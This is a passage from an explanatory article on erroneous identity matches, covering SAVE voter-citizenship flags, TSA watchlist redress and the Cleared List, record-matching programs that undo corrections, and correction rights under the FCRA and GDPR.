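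Texas could have caught many of these mistakes before it sent out the lists. The Texas Tribune reported in December 2025 that at least 218 flagged voters had registered through the public safety department, which keeps copies of the documents people show it. But the state left the checking to the counties, some of which simply wrote to voters and demanded proof.

USCIS defended the program, saying it was "doing exactly what it is supposed to do", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025). Brian Broderick, who leads the agency's verification division, acknowledged that SAVE can't always find the latest information on people born abroad, but said it was up to the states to decide how to use the results. Missouri told counties to make flagged voters temporarily unable to vote before anyone had verified the results. Broderick's answer would be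 a good one if states treated a result only as a reason to look further.

Seven states with about 35 million registered voters reported that SAVE had flagged roughly 4,200 of them as apparent noncitizens, or 0.012 percent. The false positive rate, the share of citizens wrongly flagged, must therefore be tiny. But a clerk deciding whether to cancel a registration needs the false discovery rate, the share of flagged voters who are citizens, which is far higher.

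States can continue to use the service, which the Supreme Court revived in September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Verified Voting, an election-security group, criticised the decision in *Election Security Expert Condemns Supreme Court Decision Reviving Faulty Voter Database* (2026).

### Clearing a namesake or removing a name

Travellers who have trouble at an American airport or border can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. It receives 20,000 to 30,000 applications a year, and fewer than 2 percent have any link to the watchlist. Many of the others come from people a computer had selected for a random search.

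When an application involves the watchlist, officials either record that the applicant only shares a listed person's name or review whether she still belongs on the list.

Most watchlist cases concern people who really are listed. Of the 289 cases that GAO analysed, 268 involved listed people. The government made no change in 171 of these, moved the person to a less restrictive list in 9, and removed the person in 88. Over the longer period from fiscal 2017 to 2023, 373 of 2,332 inquiries ended in removal. Because the people removed had been listed, we can learn little from removals about how often the government stops the wrong person.

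The applicant receives a letter, which may say that officials have made any necessary changes to her records but usually doesn't tell her whether she was on the list. Americans on the No Fly List can ask for confirmation that they are on it and, where possible, the reasons. Nine people did so during the period GAO studied. By the end of that period, the government had taken one of them off the No Fly List and was still considering the other eight cases.

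In March 2025, GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies about putting people on the watchlist and handling their complaints. Many are meant to reduce delay, for example by setting time limits for redress cases and for removing or changing records. GAO also recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center review its nominations of Americans every year, and that TSA analyse what redress applicants say in its feedback surveys. By August 2025, the agencies had carried out one of the 24 recommendations. In its public recommendations, GAO did not ask TSA to estimate how many misidentified passengers never apply for redress.

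### A number that means "not the same person"

When a traveller is mistaken for someone on the watchlist, TSA puts her on its Cleared List, which records the decision that she is not that person. The redress programme can also give her a seven-digit redress number. When she enters it while booking a flight, Secure Flight can find the decision and clear her without sending the match to an analyst.

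She needs the number because her name and birth date may not distinguish her from the suspect. If Secure Flight cleared everybody with those details, it would also clear a suspect who shared them.

The Cleared List included 135,094 people in February 2014, according to GAO. Each month in fiscal years 2012 and 2013, Secure Flight automatically cleared between 99.57 and 99.99 percent of the passengers who gave a number on the list.

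That rate excludes travellers who didn't give their number. Suppose travellers on the Cleared List take 100,000 flights and enter the number for 80,000 of them. If Secure Flight recognises 99.8 percent of those numbers, it misses 160. For the other 20,000 flights, it has no number to check, though an analyst may still clear the passenger.

The programme also relies on the victim to suspect a false match, apply for redress and then give her redress number every time she books. Her clearance doesn't help other people with the same name, who each have to apply themselves. It would be fairer for TSA to offer a number to every passenger it clears at the airport, since it already knows who they are. But it would then have to keep more data on innocent travellers.

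### How corrected errors return

A matching program can undo a correction the next time it runs. Suppose a hospital's program has merged the files of two women called Maria Rodriguez, and a clerk separates the files. When the program next compares the same names and birth dates, it gets the same score and merges the files again.

To prevent this, the hospital can store the clerk's decision that the two files belong to different people, much as the Cleared List does for travellers. The program has to check that decision before every merge, including merges that result from a chain of matches. The decision also has to refer to record numbers that don't change, because if a supplier renumbers its records each month, the program will treat an old record as new and repeat the mistake.

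An error can also remain in copies that other agencies hold, as the judge in Rahinah Ibrahim's case recognised. Agencies also record clearances separately. TSA uses the Cleared List, while the border agency keeps its own override records to stop repeated referrals for the same false match, so a traveller may need a correction in both places.

The voter checks created more copies. Broderick said that USCIS refers voters whom SAVE flags as noncitizens for possible criminal investigation, so a voter may still be investigated after a county removes her from its list. Senator Padilla's office (2026) wrote to California's attorney general about a whistleblower's allegation that USCIS staff were under pressure to create law-enforcement records on supposed unlawful voters, using doubtful data and reviewing 40 people a day. If this is true, such a record could remain after the voter proved her citizenship.

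An organisation can send corrections to everyone who received the original match only if it has kept a list of recipients. Missouri's counties received their first lists in November 2025 and corrected ones in early January, with instructions to restore the voters whom SAVE had flagged by mistake. In Texas, voters are reinstated without having to do anything when the public safety department provides new proof of their citizenship, according to The Texas Tribune.

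### What the law requires

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act covers companies that sell reports for decisions about credit, jobs or housing. These companies must follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy, so a company can make a mistake without breaking the law if its procedures were reasonable.

Under the Act, a person who disputes an entry is entitled to a free investigation, normally within 30 days. The company must correct or delete information that it finds inaccurate or can't verify. It may restore a deleted entry only if the source certifies that the entry is complete and accurate, and it must then notify the person within five business days. If the person asks, the company must also tell employers who received the report in the past two years, and other recipients from the past six months, that the entry was deleted.

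These rights have gaps. People-search websites often say that they don't sell reports for such decisions and that the Act therefore doesn't apply to them. After *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, people may also be unable to seek damages in federal court if the company never shared their false match with anyone else.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies much more widely, to most organisations that handle personal data. They must keep the data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Even if nobody complains, they must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.

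A person can also demand a correction. The organisation normally has a month to respond and can take two more in complicated cases. While it checks a disputed record, the person can require it to stop using the data for most purposes. For somebody whose bank is about to close their account, this pause could matter more than the final correction. The organisation must also pass the correction on to everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A separate EU directive covers police work. It also requires accuracy but lets countries restrict what they tell the people concerned.
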